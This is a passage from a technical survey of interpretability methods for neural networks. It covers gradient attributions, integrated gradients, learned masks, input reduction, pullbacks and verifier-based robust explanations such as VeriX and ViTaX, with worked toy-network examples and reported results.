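IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα.

In practice, averaging the gradient over 20 to 300 points on the line is enough. For the saturated function above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives x the correct score of 1.

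The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. At the point (α, α, α) on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the gradient of the example network's z is (2, α, α). The average of α between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so the scores are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3, the full change in z. The same calculation for the probability p gives 0.418, 0.097 and 0.097. These add up to 0.612, the rise in p from 0.269 at the baseline to 0.881.

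Different paths can satisfy completeness and still give different scores. If we raise x1 first, then x2, then x3, the scores are 2, 0 and 1, because the product changes only when we raise x3. Averaging over all such orders gives the Shapley values, which equal the integrated gradients here. The two methods differ for the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give x1 the whole change of 1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the line, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

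They used axioms to argue for the straight line, because they could think of no experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution from a faulty network or from the effects of unnatural inputs. They claimed that the straight line is the only single path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. For path methods in general, they add a condition missing from the original list: no score may be negative if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. The method is unchanged, but the case for it now depends on accepting a longer list of axioms.

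The user still has to choose the baseline, and a feature x_i that equals its baseline value x′_i always gets an attribution of zero, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero. Occlusion has the same problem when a feature equals the filler. The path from the baseline to the input also passes through points unlike the training data. For a photograph and a black baseline, these points are darkened copies of the photograph, and for a text they are embeddings that belong to no words.

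### Learned masks

Fong and Vedaldi use gradients to search for an informative mask instead of reading the scores from the gradient directly. Each pixel gets a mask value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), and hiding means blurring, replacing with a constant colour or adding noise. Their deletion game looks for a small region whose removal makes the label c improbable:

minimise λ · Σ_i (1 − m_i) + f_c(image masked with m).

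The first term penalizes hiding pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A preservation game does the reverse and looks for a small region that keeps the label probable when everything else is hidden. In both cases, gradient descent adjusts all mask values together for 300 steps, so the search can account for regions that matter only in combination.

Take the example network at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the filler and z as the score to lower. With a penalty of 1.5 per hidden input, the best mask hides only x1. With a penalty of 0.5, the best mask also hides either x2 or x3. Hiding both would increase the penalty without lowering z further, since hiding one already makes their product zero. Two masks are therefore equally good, but a search returns only one of them.

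An optimiser also finds flaws in the network. Without restrictions, Fong and Vedaldi's masks produced fine swirls along the rim of a cup, or sharp shapes in the sky instead of removing the pole that the label referred to. Such masks lower the label's probability by exploiting these flaws, so they reveal little about how the network handles ordinary pictures. Fong and Vedaldi therefore made the masks coarse (28 × 28 values, enlarged to the size of the image), penalised differences between neighbouring values and shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search. They mostly used blur, which creates fewer sharp edges.

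Anyone can test these explanations by blurring the highlighted region and running the network again. For one photograph of a truck, another method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the probability more than blurring the jar did. The training pictures for that label seemed to contain more spoons than jars. On average, their masks also led to smaller boxes than the other methods' maps when the aim was to remove 80 to 99 percent of the label's probability.

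The small region that decides a network's output may not lie on the object. In a test of whether the strongest point of a map lies on the object, learned masks scored 37.5 percent, about the same as the plain gradient (36.4) and lower than occlusion (44.5). Fong and Vedaldi had not expected masks to do especially well on this test, because a mask is meant to find the decisive region, even if that region is something other than the object, such as a spoon.

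### The Jacobian as a probe of sensitivity

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) studied how few pixels must change to alter a network's label. They treated this as a security problem, but their results also measure how sensitive a network is to its inputs. They trained a toy network to compute the logical AND of two inputs, and its output jumped from 0.11 at (1, 0.37) to 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The derivative of the output is large only in a narrow band of inputs, so it indicates where such jumps can happen.

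For a classifier, they score each input i by how much raising it would favour a chosen label t over all the others. Let a_i be the derivative of output t with respect to input i, and b_i the sum of the derivatives of all other outputs. Then

S_i = 0 if a_i < 0 or b_i > 0, and S_i = a_i · |b_i| otherwise.

If the outputs are probabilities, b_i equals −a_i because the probabilities sum to one, so any nonzero score is a_i². At (1, 1, 1) in the example network, the scores for "yes" are 0.044, 0.011 and 0.011. All three scores for "no" are zero because raising any input makes "no" less probable. Making "no" more probable requires a mirrored rule for lowering inputs. Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives one layer before the softmax, because the softmax produced extreme values that made the scores less accurate. At that layer, b_i need not equal −a_i, so an input can meet one of the rule's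 two conditions without meeting the other.

The greedy search computes the Jacobian, changes the inputs with the highest score, and repeats both steps on the new image until the network predicts label t or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. It recomputes the Jacobian because each change alters the derivatives. Few single pixels satisfied both conditions, so the experiment scored pixels in pairs.

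Papernot and colleagues tried this on 30,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with each of the nine wrong labels as the target. The network predicted the target label in 97.10 percent of the 270,000 cases. The successful images differed from the originals in 4.02 percent of their pixels on average, or 32 out of 784. When no more than about 14 percent of the pixels had changed, people named the digit correctly in 90 percent of cases, compared with 95.3 percent for unaltered digits. The labels 1 and 7 were difficult targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

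These numbers make any gradient map harder to interpret. A high score may mark a pixel that carries evidence a person would recognise, or one to which the network is merely oversensitive, and the map alone does not show which. Papernot's network was small and its images simple, but Fong and Vedaldi had the same problem with photographs when their masks formed swirls on a cup.

### Estimating a word swap

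In text, one can take the gradient with respect to the embedding of each word. The formula for small steps then gives an estimate of what happens when one word replaces another:

change in output ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient.

With BERT's vocabulary, a 20-token text has more than 600,000 possible single-token swaps. Testing each swap would take a separate run of the network, but the formula estimates the effects of all of them with one gradient and some multiplications, so it can help narrow down a search for edited texts. If the new embedding is the zero vector, the formula estimates the effect of removing a word.

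The estimate is reliable only for small steps, and word swaps are rarely small. Suppose x2 and x3 in the example network are the two coordinates of a word's embedding, and x1 stays at 1. The current word is at (1, 1), where the gradient for these coordinates is also (1, 1).

| New word at | Estimated change in z | True change in z |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | −0.2 | −0.19 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | 0 |
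| (−1, 3) | 0 | −4 |

The estimate is almost right for the nearby word. It predicts a large drop for the second word, but the drop does not happen because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Running the network on a shortlist of promising swaps would expose this mistake, though it would not help with the third word, which never gets onto the shortlist.

The estimate can still work well in practice. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used it to choose which words to remove, and report in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that this gave the same words as trying every deletion.

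### Input reduction

If a method can identify the important words, removing the unimportant ones should leave a readable core. Feng and colleagues tested this by repeatedly removing the word with the lowest estimated importance as long as the prediction stayed the same. They used three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the question in the first two tasks and only the second sentence in the third.

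One question about a paragraph on the inventor Nikola Tesla was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When only the word "did" was left, the network gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. To find the shortest versions, Feng and colleagues kept several candidates at each step instead of one. The shortened inputs averaged 2.27 words for questions about paragraphs, 2.30 for questions about pictures and 1.50 for sentence pairs.

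People could not do the same. Their score on the paragraph questions, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76.1 to 40.6 percent. When asked to choose between a reduced question about a paragraph and one shortened at random, they chose the reduced one only 53.7 percent of the time.

Feng and colleagues see two causes. The first is that the networks are overconfident, because they were never trained to be uncertain about nonsense. One question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised, and the accompanying paragraph named the training grounds of two teams. "Broncos" was still the first word removed, and the network's confidence hardly changed. The gradient correctly showed that the network ignored the word, so the fault was in the network.

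The second cause is that the importance of words is unstable. Removing a word that barely affects the prediction can rearrange the importance of all the others. In one question about a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. A gradient describes the model's response only near one input, so it doesn't show how that response will change after the next deletion.

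To reduce the overconfidence, Feng and colleagues trained the networks further to give uncertain answers to the reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". The average length of reduced paragraph questions rose to 4.97 words, and people's score on them rose to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened inputs brought no such improvement. The networks date from before BERT, so the exact lengths may not carry over to transformers. In transformers too, however, a prediction that survives one series of deletions may still change when other words fill the gaps, so the single word "did" is not a robust explanation.

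### Noisy maps and randomised weights

Gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered dots. One reason is that the gradients of many layers change abruptly. For example, the function max(x1, x2) has the gradient (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00), although its output is 1 at both points. A deep network contains many such functions, and a barely visible change to the image makes the gradients of some of them jump.

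SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) measures how much a map changes, relative to its size, under the worst of several small perturbations. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the change was 95 percent for the plain gradient and 64 percent for SmoothGrad. Averaging helps, but it requires many more passes, and the change is still large. Benfenati and colleagues instead use gradients and noise as a baseline for exploring equivalence classes.

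A cleaner map is not necessarily more accurate. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of networks with random ones and recomputed the maps. This erased everything the networks had learned, yet some maps barely changed, so those maps cannot show what the networks learned from training.

Gradient times input shows how this can happen. One of its two factors is the image itself, so in a photograph of a white dog on a black background, the background gets zero and the outline of the dog appears whatever the weights are. Including the image can be defended, because a black pixel adds nothing to the score in a linear classifier. The test then shows that a recognisable outline is no evidence of learning, but not that the scores inside the outline are wrong. Passing the test is also only weak evidence in a method's favour, since any quantity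 that depends on the weights will change when they do.

### Pullbacks and PullbackAscent

Satkiewicz and colleagues question whether the gradient is the right quantity to start from. Apart from constant terms, one can write many networks as f(x) = W(x) · x, a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input. The gradient then has two parts, one from the matrix as it stands and one from the way the matrix changes with x. Satkiewicz and colleagues keep only the first part. If u is the vector that selects a label, their explanation is

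ν(x) = W(x)ᵀ u,

which they call the pullback of u. It is a direction in the input space and should not be confused with the pullback metric, which measures distance there.

In the example network, the product x2·x3 resembles attention, with x2 as the value and x3 as its weight. Holding the weight fixed gives the pullback (2, 1, 0) at (1, 1, 1). Multiplied by the input, its entries add up to 3, which is z without its constant −1, so the product is no longer counted twice. But the entry for x3 is now 0, although changing x3 would change the score. In a transformer, the method likewise sends the signal back only through the values and ignores how a word affects the attention weights. The result also depends on how the network is built. If x2 and x3 exchanged roles, the pullback would be (2, 0, 1).

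For layers with ReLU, the pullback and the gradient are identical, so Satkiewicz and colleagues also soften how these layers pass the signal backward. A ReLU unit normally passes on the whole backward signal if its input z is positive and blocks it otherwise. The softened version multiplies the signal by Φ(z/0.6), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A unit at −0.3, which would normally block the signal, passes on 31 percent of it, and a unit at 0.3 passes on 69 percent. Layers that select the largest number in a small window are softened similarly, so that the smaller numbers also receive a share of the signal. Only the backward pass changes, so the network's predictions stay the same. The softening imitates an average over nearby inputs without the repeated runs that SmoothGrad needs.

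PullbackAscent follows this softened direction for several steps:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the soft pullback for the chosen label and scale it to length 1.
3. Move the image 20 units in that direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, normally five times in all.
5. Return the difference between the final image and the original.

If W(x) stayed fixed, every step would raise the label's score. This motivates the method but doesn't guarantee a higher score, because each step also changes W(x). With the label "ostrich" and ten steps, PullbackAscent added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without any ostriches. GradientAscent, which takes the same steps along the gradient, mostly produces noise.

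The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG, as well as PVT, a vision transformer. Infidelity is the squared error when the explanation predicts how much a random perturbation will change the score. Focus measures how much of the explanation falls on the right pictures in a mosaic, and sensitivity is the measure of instability on which SmoothGrad scored 0.64. The results for ResNet-50 were:

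| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.952 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.639 |
| Integrated gradients | 66.8 | 0.626 | 0.788 |
| GradientAscent | 29.5 | 0.584 | 1.267 |
| Soft pullback, one pass | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.119 |
| PullbackAscent | 5.4 | 0.726 | 0.244 |

On this network, most of the gain comes from the softening, and the additional steps slightly worsen two of the three measures. The steps matter more on the transformer, where going from one to five steps lowered infidelity from 6.2 to 1.6 but also lowered focus from 0.617 to 0.554. PullbackAscent had lower infidelity than GradientAscent on all three networks, by factors of 5.5 on ResNet-50, 3.3 on VGG and 2.8 on PVT.

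Satkiewicz and colleagues also replaced gradients with pullbacks in four procedures, including SmoothGrad, and compared the two versions of each procedure on five measures. The pullback did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons, the gradient did better in 7, and 7 were inconclusive. The advantage was less consistent on the transformer, where the pullback did better in 13 of 20 comparisons and the gradient in 5.

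PullbackAscent did worse than GradientAscent on one further check. Explanations for two different labels of the same image should differ, but on ResNet-50 their average correlation was 0.212 for PullbackAscent and 0.002 for GradientAscent. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that PullbackAscent reuses features that several labels share. That is plausible for similar labels, such as two breeds of dog, but the second label was chosen at random from a thousand. Their six measures did not include the weight-randomisation test, which would be informative here because the pictures are so clean.

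The clean pictures also leave out the network's real responses to noise-like changes, which the altered digits demonstrated and the gradient captures accurately. In ReLU networks, the pullback looks better only because softening departs from the network's exact local behaviour. The low infidelity suggests that the softened direction better predicts the effect of larger perturbations, which is often what people want from an explanation. For tiny changes, the gradient is still correct. All of these experiments used image classifiers, and Satkiewicz and colleagues leave language models to future work.

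## Smallest explanations with a proof of robustness

Deleting words one by one, as Feng and colleagues did, tests only some of the possible changes to an input. A robust explanation comes with a proof that no allowed change to the features outside the explanation alters the label. The proof comes from a verifier, a program that analyzes every input in a region at once. Sampling can miss an input that changes the label, even with thousands of masked copies.

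### The condition

Let M(x) be the label of an input x, and let B_i be the set of values that feature i may take. A set E of features is a robust explanation if

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ with x′_i = x_i for all i in E and x′_i in B_i for all other i.

The complete set of features always meets this condition, because it leaves nothing to change. Useful explanations are therefore small, in one of two senses. A robust explanation is minimal if dropping any one of its features breaks the guarantee. If the user gives each feature a positive cost, a robust explanation has least cost when no other robust explanation has a lower total cost. With equal costs, this means the fewest features. A least-cost explanation is always minimal, but a minimal one may not have the least cost. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a three-feature classifier, and the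 small example network behaves the same way.

Suppose each input of that network can move by up to 0.8 from its value at (1, 1, 1), so that it lies between 0.2 and 1.8. The label stays "yes" if z = 2·x1 + x2·x3 − 1 stays above zero.

| Fixed inputs | Lowest possible z | Robust explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.56 | No |
| x2 only, or x3 only | −0.40 | No |
| x1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| x2 and x3 | 0.40 | Yes |

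Fixing x2 and x3 is enough, and neither can be dropped, so this set is minimal. It isn't the smallest, because fixing x1 alone also works. If x1 had a weight of 3 and the others 1 each, the pair would be preferred for its lower total weight. The condition requires only that the label stay the same. With x1 fixed, the probability of "yes" can still vary between 0.74 and 0.99, whereas an equivalence class would require it to stay constant.

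The smallest explanation depends on the allowed range as well as the network. If each input may move by only 0.5, z cannot fall below 0.25, so no input has to stay fixed and the explanation is empty. If each may move by 1.5, fixing x1 is no longer enough, because x2 = −0.5 and x3 = 2.5 give z = −0.25. The smallest explanations are then {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. If each may move by 2 or more, all three inputs must stay fixed.

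### Words as features

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, applied this idea to text. Their features are whole words, so freeing a word means letting all the numbers in its embedding vary. They consider two kinds of allowed change:

- **A ball.** The embedding may move to any point within a distance ε of the original.
- **A box around neighbours.** The k words with the nearest embeddings determine the smallest box that contains them, and the embedding may move anywhere in that box.

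If three neighbours of a word have the two-dimensional embeddings (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 3), the box runs from 0 to 2 in the first dimension and from 0 to 3 in the second. This box contains all three neighbours, and the boxes for all the free words together contain every combination of neighbours across the text. With 20 free words and 15 neighbours for each, there are about 3 × 10²³ such texts, far too many to test one by one.

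The box also contains points that don't correspond to any word, such as its corner at (2, 3), so a proof for the box covers these points as well as every real substitution. A counterexample is harder to interpret because it may be one of these points, and it can force a word into the explanation even if no real substitution would change the label.

An earlier definition by Ignatiev and colleagues put no limit on the changes. In a continuous embedding space of many dimensions, some point will then almost always change the label, so the explanation becomes the whole text. Even with a small ball (ε = 0.1), La Malfa and colleagues found that the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the whole review.

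Neighbour boxes can have the opposite weakness. La Malfa and colleagues trained the embeddings on the same task as the classifiers, judging whether a text is positive or negative. This moves words of similar sentiment closer together, so the neighbours of "dull" will mostly be negative. A proof that the prediction stays the same as "dull" varies within its box therefore doesn't cover replacing it with "superb".

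### Searching for the cheapest set

A text of 50 words has more than 10¹⁵ subsets, so checking each one is out of the question. La Malfa and colleagues adapted two search algorithms, both of which call a verifier repeatedly. One of them learns from counterexamples:

1. Choose the cheapest set of words that includes at least one changed word from every counterexample found so far. At the start there are no counterexamples, so the set is empty.
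2. Fix these words, free all the others and run the verifier.
3. If no allowed change alters the label, return the set.
4. Otherwise, add the new counterexample to the collection and go back to step 1.

A robust explanation must fix at least one of the words that each counterexample changed, or that counterexample would still be possible. The algorithm always tries the lowest-cost set that meets this requirement, so the first set to pass the check has the lowest possible cost. In the example network, the counterexamples (0.2, 0.2, 1) and (0.2, 1, 0.2) both change the label to "no". The first changes x1 and x2, and the second changes x1 and x3. x1 alone is the smallest set that includes a changed input from each, and the verifier confirms that fixing x1 is enough.

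The other algorithm looks instead at sets of words that can vary without changing the label, and searches for the one with the highest total cost. It tries each word both as free to vary and as fixed, and skips a branch when that branch can't improve on the best set found so far. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Counterexamples that change only a few words narrow the choice most, so La Malfa and colleagues added a random search for them. For the text "insanely hilarious!", this cut the first algorithm's time from 88 to 9 seconds. For another short text, it cut the time from over two hours to 79 seconds, although the second algorithm needed less than a second. For a third text, the second algorithm took 931 seconds and the first took 159.

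The networks were small, with up to six layers and about 20,000 parameters. They represented each word by five numbers and read at most 100 words. La Malfa and colleagues explained 40 texts from each of three collections, two of film reviews and one of Twitter posts. In tests with balls, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 lengthened the explanations from 5 to 7.5 words. The reported times rose from 64 to 3,563 seconds for the first algorithm and from 8 to 2,540 seconds for the second. The spread between texts was almost as large as the reported times.

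### What the word explanations revealed

The explanations helped to find faults in the classifiers. One network labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative, and its explanation included "not", which suggests it had missed the double negation. Explanations for less accurate networks included words such as "film" and "and".

The same tools can test for bias. Suppose the name of a director or an actor should not affect the label of a review. The verifier fixes all the other words and lets the names vary. If the label can change, every robust explanation must include a name, and La Malfa and colleagues call the decision biased. They found such bias in a review that began with "Austin Powers in Goldmember" and in another about the film *Frida*. In the *Frida* review, the box for each word covered 375 neighbours, which allows much larger changes and makes a finding of bias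 less surprising.

La Malfa and colleagues also tested Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, which looks for words that keep the label the same in nearly all of a sample of altered texts. For fully connected networks on one set of film reviews, the words Anchors chose kept the label in 99.6 percent of cases on average, but only 12.5 percent of these explanations were robust within the neighbour boxes. None were robust for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position. Some of these failures may occur only at points that correspond to no words, so they might never arise in real texts. Anchors also isn't designed to guarantee this kind of robustness. A user who wants that guarantee can start the search from the words Anchors chose and find the smallest addition that makes the set robust.

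### How a verifier reaches a decision

A verifier must show that the predicted label's score exceeds all others throughout a region. It starts by computing bounds on the values in each layer from the bounds on the layer before. These bounds always contain the true values but are often too wide. For example, if x1 lies between 0.2 and 1.8, simple interval arithmetic places x1 − x1 between −1.6 and 1.6, although it is always zero.

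If the bounds are too wide to settle the question, the verifier can divide the region. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes the usual method for ReLU networks. The verifier selects a unit and considers positive and negative inputs to it separately. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier keeps dividing until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. With n undecided units, there may be 2ⁿ cases.

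A sound verifier never certifies a region that contains a counterexample. A complete one also always reaches a decision, given enough time. In practice, researchers set time limits or use only the bounds, so the result can be "unknown". Keeping a feature in the explanation when its result is unknown preserves the guarantee, but the explanation may no longer be minimal.

### VeriX

Least-cost searches become too slow for images with hundreds of pixels. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, therefore settle for a minimal explanation, which they can find by checking each pixel once. Their method, VeriX, works as follows:

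1. Measure the sensitivity of each pixel by setting it to zero or inverting it and recording how the network's confidence changes. This is occlusion with a square one pixel wide.
2. Rank the pixels from least to most sensitive.
3. Take the next pixel and let it vary by up to ε, together with all the pixels freed so far. Keep the rest fixed.
4. Run the verifier to find out whether the label can change.
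5. If it cannot, leave the pixel free. If it can, add the pixel to the explanation and store the counterexample as a counterfactual.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the remaining pixels.

One pass is enough because the set of free pixels only grows. A counterexample that kept a pixel in the explanation remains valid after later pixels become free, so that pixel need not be checked again.

The order can determine the result. For the example network, the sensitivity ranking puts x2 and x3 before x1:

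| Order | Check | Lowest z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x3, x1 | Free x2 | 1.20 | Leave x2 free |
| | Free x2 and x3 | 1.04 | Leave x3 free |
| | Free all three | −0.56 | Keep x1, store (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
| x1, x2, x3 | Free x1 | 0.40 | Leave x1 free |
| | Free x1 and x2 | −0.40 | Keep x2, store (0.2, 0.2, 1) |
| | Free x1 and x3 | −0.40 | Keep x3, store (0.2, 1, 0.2) |

Both explanations are minimal, but the sensitivity ranking gives the smaller one. On MNIST digits, with changes of up to 5 percent of the brightness range, Wu, Wu and Barrett's explanations averaged 181 of the 784 pixels with this ranking and 294 with a random one.

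The stored counterfactuals require no extra computation and show why each pixel belongs to the explanation. For one digit "1", Wu, Wu and Barrett marked the pixels that rule out "8", "5" and "2". Many were in the black background, where white strokes would turn one digit into another. But a counterfactual may also change every free pixel slightly, as the stored input (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) does in the example, so it can look like noise. Counterfactuals made with generative models, by contrast, are meant to show a change that people recognise.

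VeriX also works for networks that output a number instead of a label, if the user states how much the number may change. Wu, Wu and Barrett applied it to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway from a 27 × 54 pixel camera image. The explanations contained the centre line and a more distant line. Some also contained an area at the bottom middle, where the network apparently uses the absence of the centre line as evidence.

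Finding an explanation took 175 seconds on average for the digits. For traffic signs from the GTSRB collection, with changes of up to 0.5 percent, it took 854 seconds and the explanation contained 357 pixels. VeriX took even longer on convolutional networks, needing 83 minutes per digit and 3.6 hours per traffic sign with changes of up to 3 percent.

Checking only the bounds cut the average time on the digits to 106 seconds, but the explanations grew from 181 to 331 pixels. On the traffic signs it saved no time, and the explanations grew from 357 to 385 pixels. Checking only the bounds also let VeriX handle larger networks. For a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU units, it found an explanation in about 2.4 hours on average.

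### VeriX+

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) improves both the ranking and the search. To rank pixels, its method, VeriX+, lets each pixel vary by ε and computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted label, instead of turning the pixel black or inverting it. Pixels that leave this bound high come first because they are more likely to be unimportant. This ranking uses the same range of changes as the later proof, and it leads to smaller explanations.

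Two other changes save time. VeriX+ tries to free half the pixels at once and splits that half further only if the check fails. If all the pixels are unimportant, this takes two checks instead of hundreds, but if most belong to the explanation, it can take more checks than VeriX. The explanation stays the same because VeriX+ processes the pixels in the same order. Within each check, VeriX+ compares the predicted label with the most probable other labels first, since a counterexample is most likely to have one of them.

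The allowed change was 5 percent for the digits and 1 percent for the traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. Each sign and photograph has 1,024 pixels.

| Images and network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
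| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

The explanations of the digits hardly shrank, perhaps because they were already close to the smallest possible. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the explanation still included more than half the image, so a person can learn little from it about what the network uses.

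Wu, Li and colleagues also adapted QuickXplain, an older algorithm that divides the features differently. With the old ranking, it reduced the explanations for the convolutional traffic-sign network from 569 to 506 pixels. With the new ranking, it reduced them by only half a pixel, and the time rose from 251 to 330 seconds.

The size of an explanation can help identify wrong predictions and inputs that aren't digits. For a fully connected network trained to classify digits, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. Explanation size distinguished correct from wrong predictions about as well as the network's confidence, which takes only one run of the network to compute. It was better than confidence at recognising pictures that weren't digits, scoring 0.93 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.98 for traffic signs on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

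### What the guarantee covers

How much a proof of robustness means depends on the changes it allows. With 256 brightness steps, a change of 5 percent is about 12 steps, and a change of 0.5 percent is a single step. The VeriX explanations for traffic signs at 0.5 percent therefore mean that the label stays the same if 357 pixels keep their values and the other 667 become at most one step brighter or darker. The proof doesn't cover a shadow or a sticker on the sign. Even a proof for 5 percent doesn't cover moving a digit one pixel to the left, because that turns some black pixels white.

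A larger range makes the guarantee stronger but the explanation longer. Wu, Wu and Barrett showed this with a picture of a zero. When each pixel could change by 1 percent, the label was guaranteed to stay the same even with no pixels fixed, so the explanation was empty. Larger ranges added pixels to the explanation, and the shape of the zero appeared. Wu, Wu and Barrett suggest showing the explanations for several ranges in one picture, since no single ε is correct for every purpose.

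Differences in the range of allowed changes also affect comparisons with other methods. Wu, Wu and Barrett tested Anchors by keeping the parts of an image it chose and replacing the rest with other images. Across 1,000 replacements per image, the label stayed the same every time for 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations. They report 100 percent for VeriX, but that figure follows from its proof for changes of 5 and 0.5 percent. The proof does not cover a completely different background, so the two results are not directly comparable.

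### Targeted explanations

Not all errors are equally serious. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is in more danger than one that mistakes it for a no-passing sign. VeriX looks for any change of label, and so the easiest error may determine the explanation. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, let the user choose the dangerous label t. Their method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by the size of the gradient of t's score, from most to least sensitive. It then uses binary search to find the largest group from the top of the ranking that can vary by ε without t overtaking the original label y. If A is this group, the condition is

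lowest score of y > highest score of t, for all allowed changes to the pixels in A.

ViTaX reverses the guarantee of VeriX by letting the pixels in its explanation vary and fixing the others. In the example network, with "no" as the target and a range of 0.8, x1 has the largest gradient. Letting x1 vary is safe, but letting both x1 and x2 vary is not, so ViTaX would return x1. The inputs x2 and x3 stay fixed and form the robust explanation.

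On digits, ViTaX returned 121 pixels on average in 12 seconds, compared with 472 pixels in 700 seconds for VeriX. On traffic signs, it returned 31 features in 47 seconds, compared with 765 in 1,536 seconds. Much of the time difference comes from the number of checks, since binary search needs only about ten for 784 pixels. The sizes measure different things, because ViTaX's 121 pixels are those that may vary, and its guarantee depends on the other 663 staying fixed.

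For the same reason, a smaller ViTaX explanation is not necessarily better. It may mean that the network is fragile, or that the bounds were too loose to certify more pixels. In one comparison, an approximate verification method gave 111 pixels and an exact one gave 130. A simpler reading is that looser bounds certify less, though Wang and colleagues suggest that the approximate method may lead to a more critical set. In VeriX, loose bounds make the explanation larger instead.

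ViTaX's pixels were more relevant to the chosen error than VeriX's. Wang and colleagues changed the selected pixels and measured how far the output moved towards t. ViTaX scored 0.56 on digits and 0.78 on traffic signs, while VeriX scored 0.16 and 0.10. Part of this gap is expected, because ViTaX selects pixels by their effect on t. In another test, they fixed the selected pixels and replaced the rest with material from images labelled t. On traffic signs, the network did not assign label t in 93 percent of cases with VeriX's explanations and 70 percent with ViTaX's, although VeriX had fixed about 25 times as many features.

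The targeted guarantee is also narrower. The experiments required only that y score higher than t, so a third label could still score higher than both. For example, a network that can't classify a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign might still classify it as a no-passing sign.

### Larger networks and incomplete answers

As networks grow, more checks time out. De Palma and colleagues report that even finding one counterexample can be impractical for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU units. VeriX adds a pixel to the explanation whenever the verifier fails to decide, and on such networks these pixels can cover much of the image. De Palma and colleagues therefore divide the features into three groups. Invariants can vary without changing the label, counterfactual features have a known counterexample, and unknown features have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

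Their method, FaVeX, also lets the unknown features vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In one example with nine features, the standard search kept features 6, 7 and 9, but kept 7 and 9 only because the verifier ran out of time. FaVeX kept features 6, 7, 8 and 9. It found counterexamples for all of them except 7, which remained unknown. Fixing all four still guarantees the label. To save time, FaVeX reuses cases from earlier checks and switches between testing features in groups and one at a time. De Palma and colleagues used it to explain a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units. The counterfactual pixels covered only a small part of the image and suggested a recognisable change of digit.

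*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first explains a simplified network, constructed so that a robust explanation for it also holds for the original. This explanation may contain more features than are necessary for the original, so the method restores detail to the network step by step and shortens the explanation each time.

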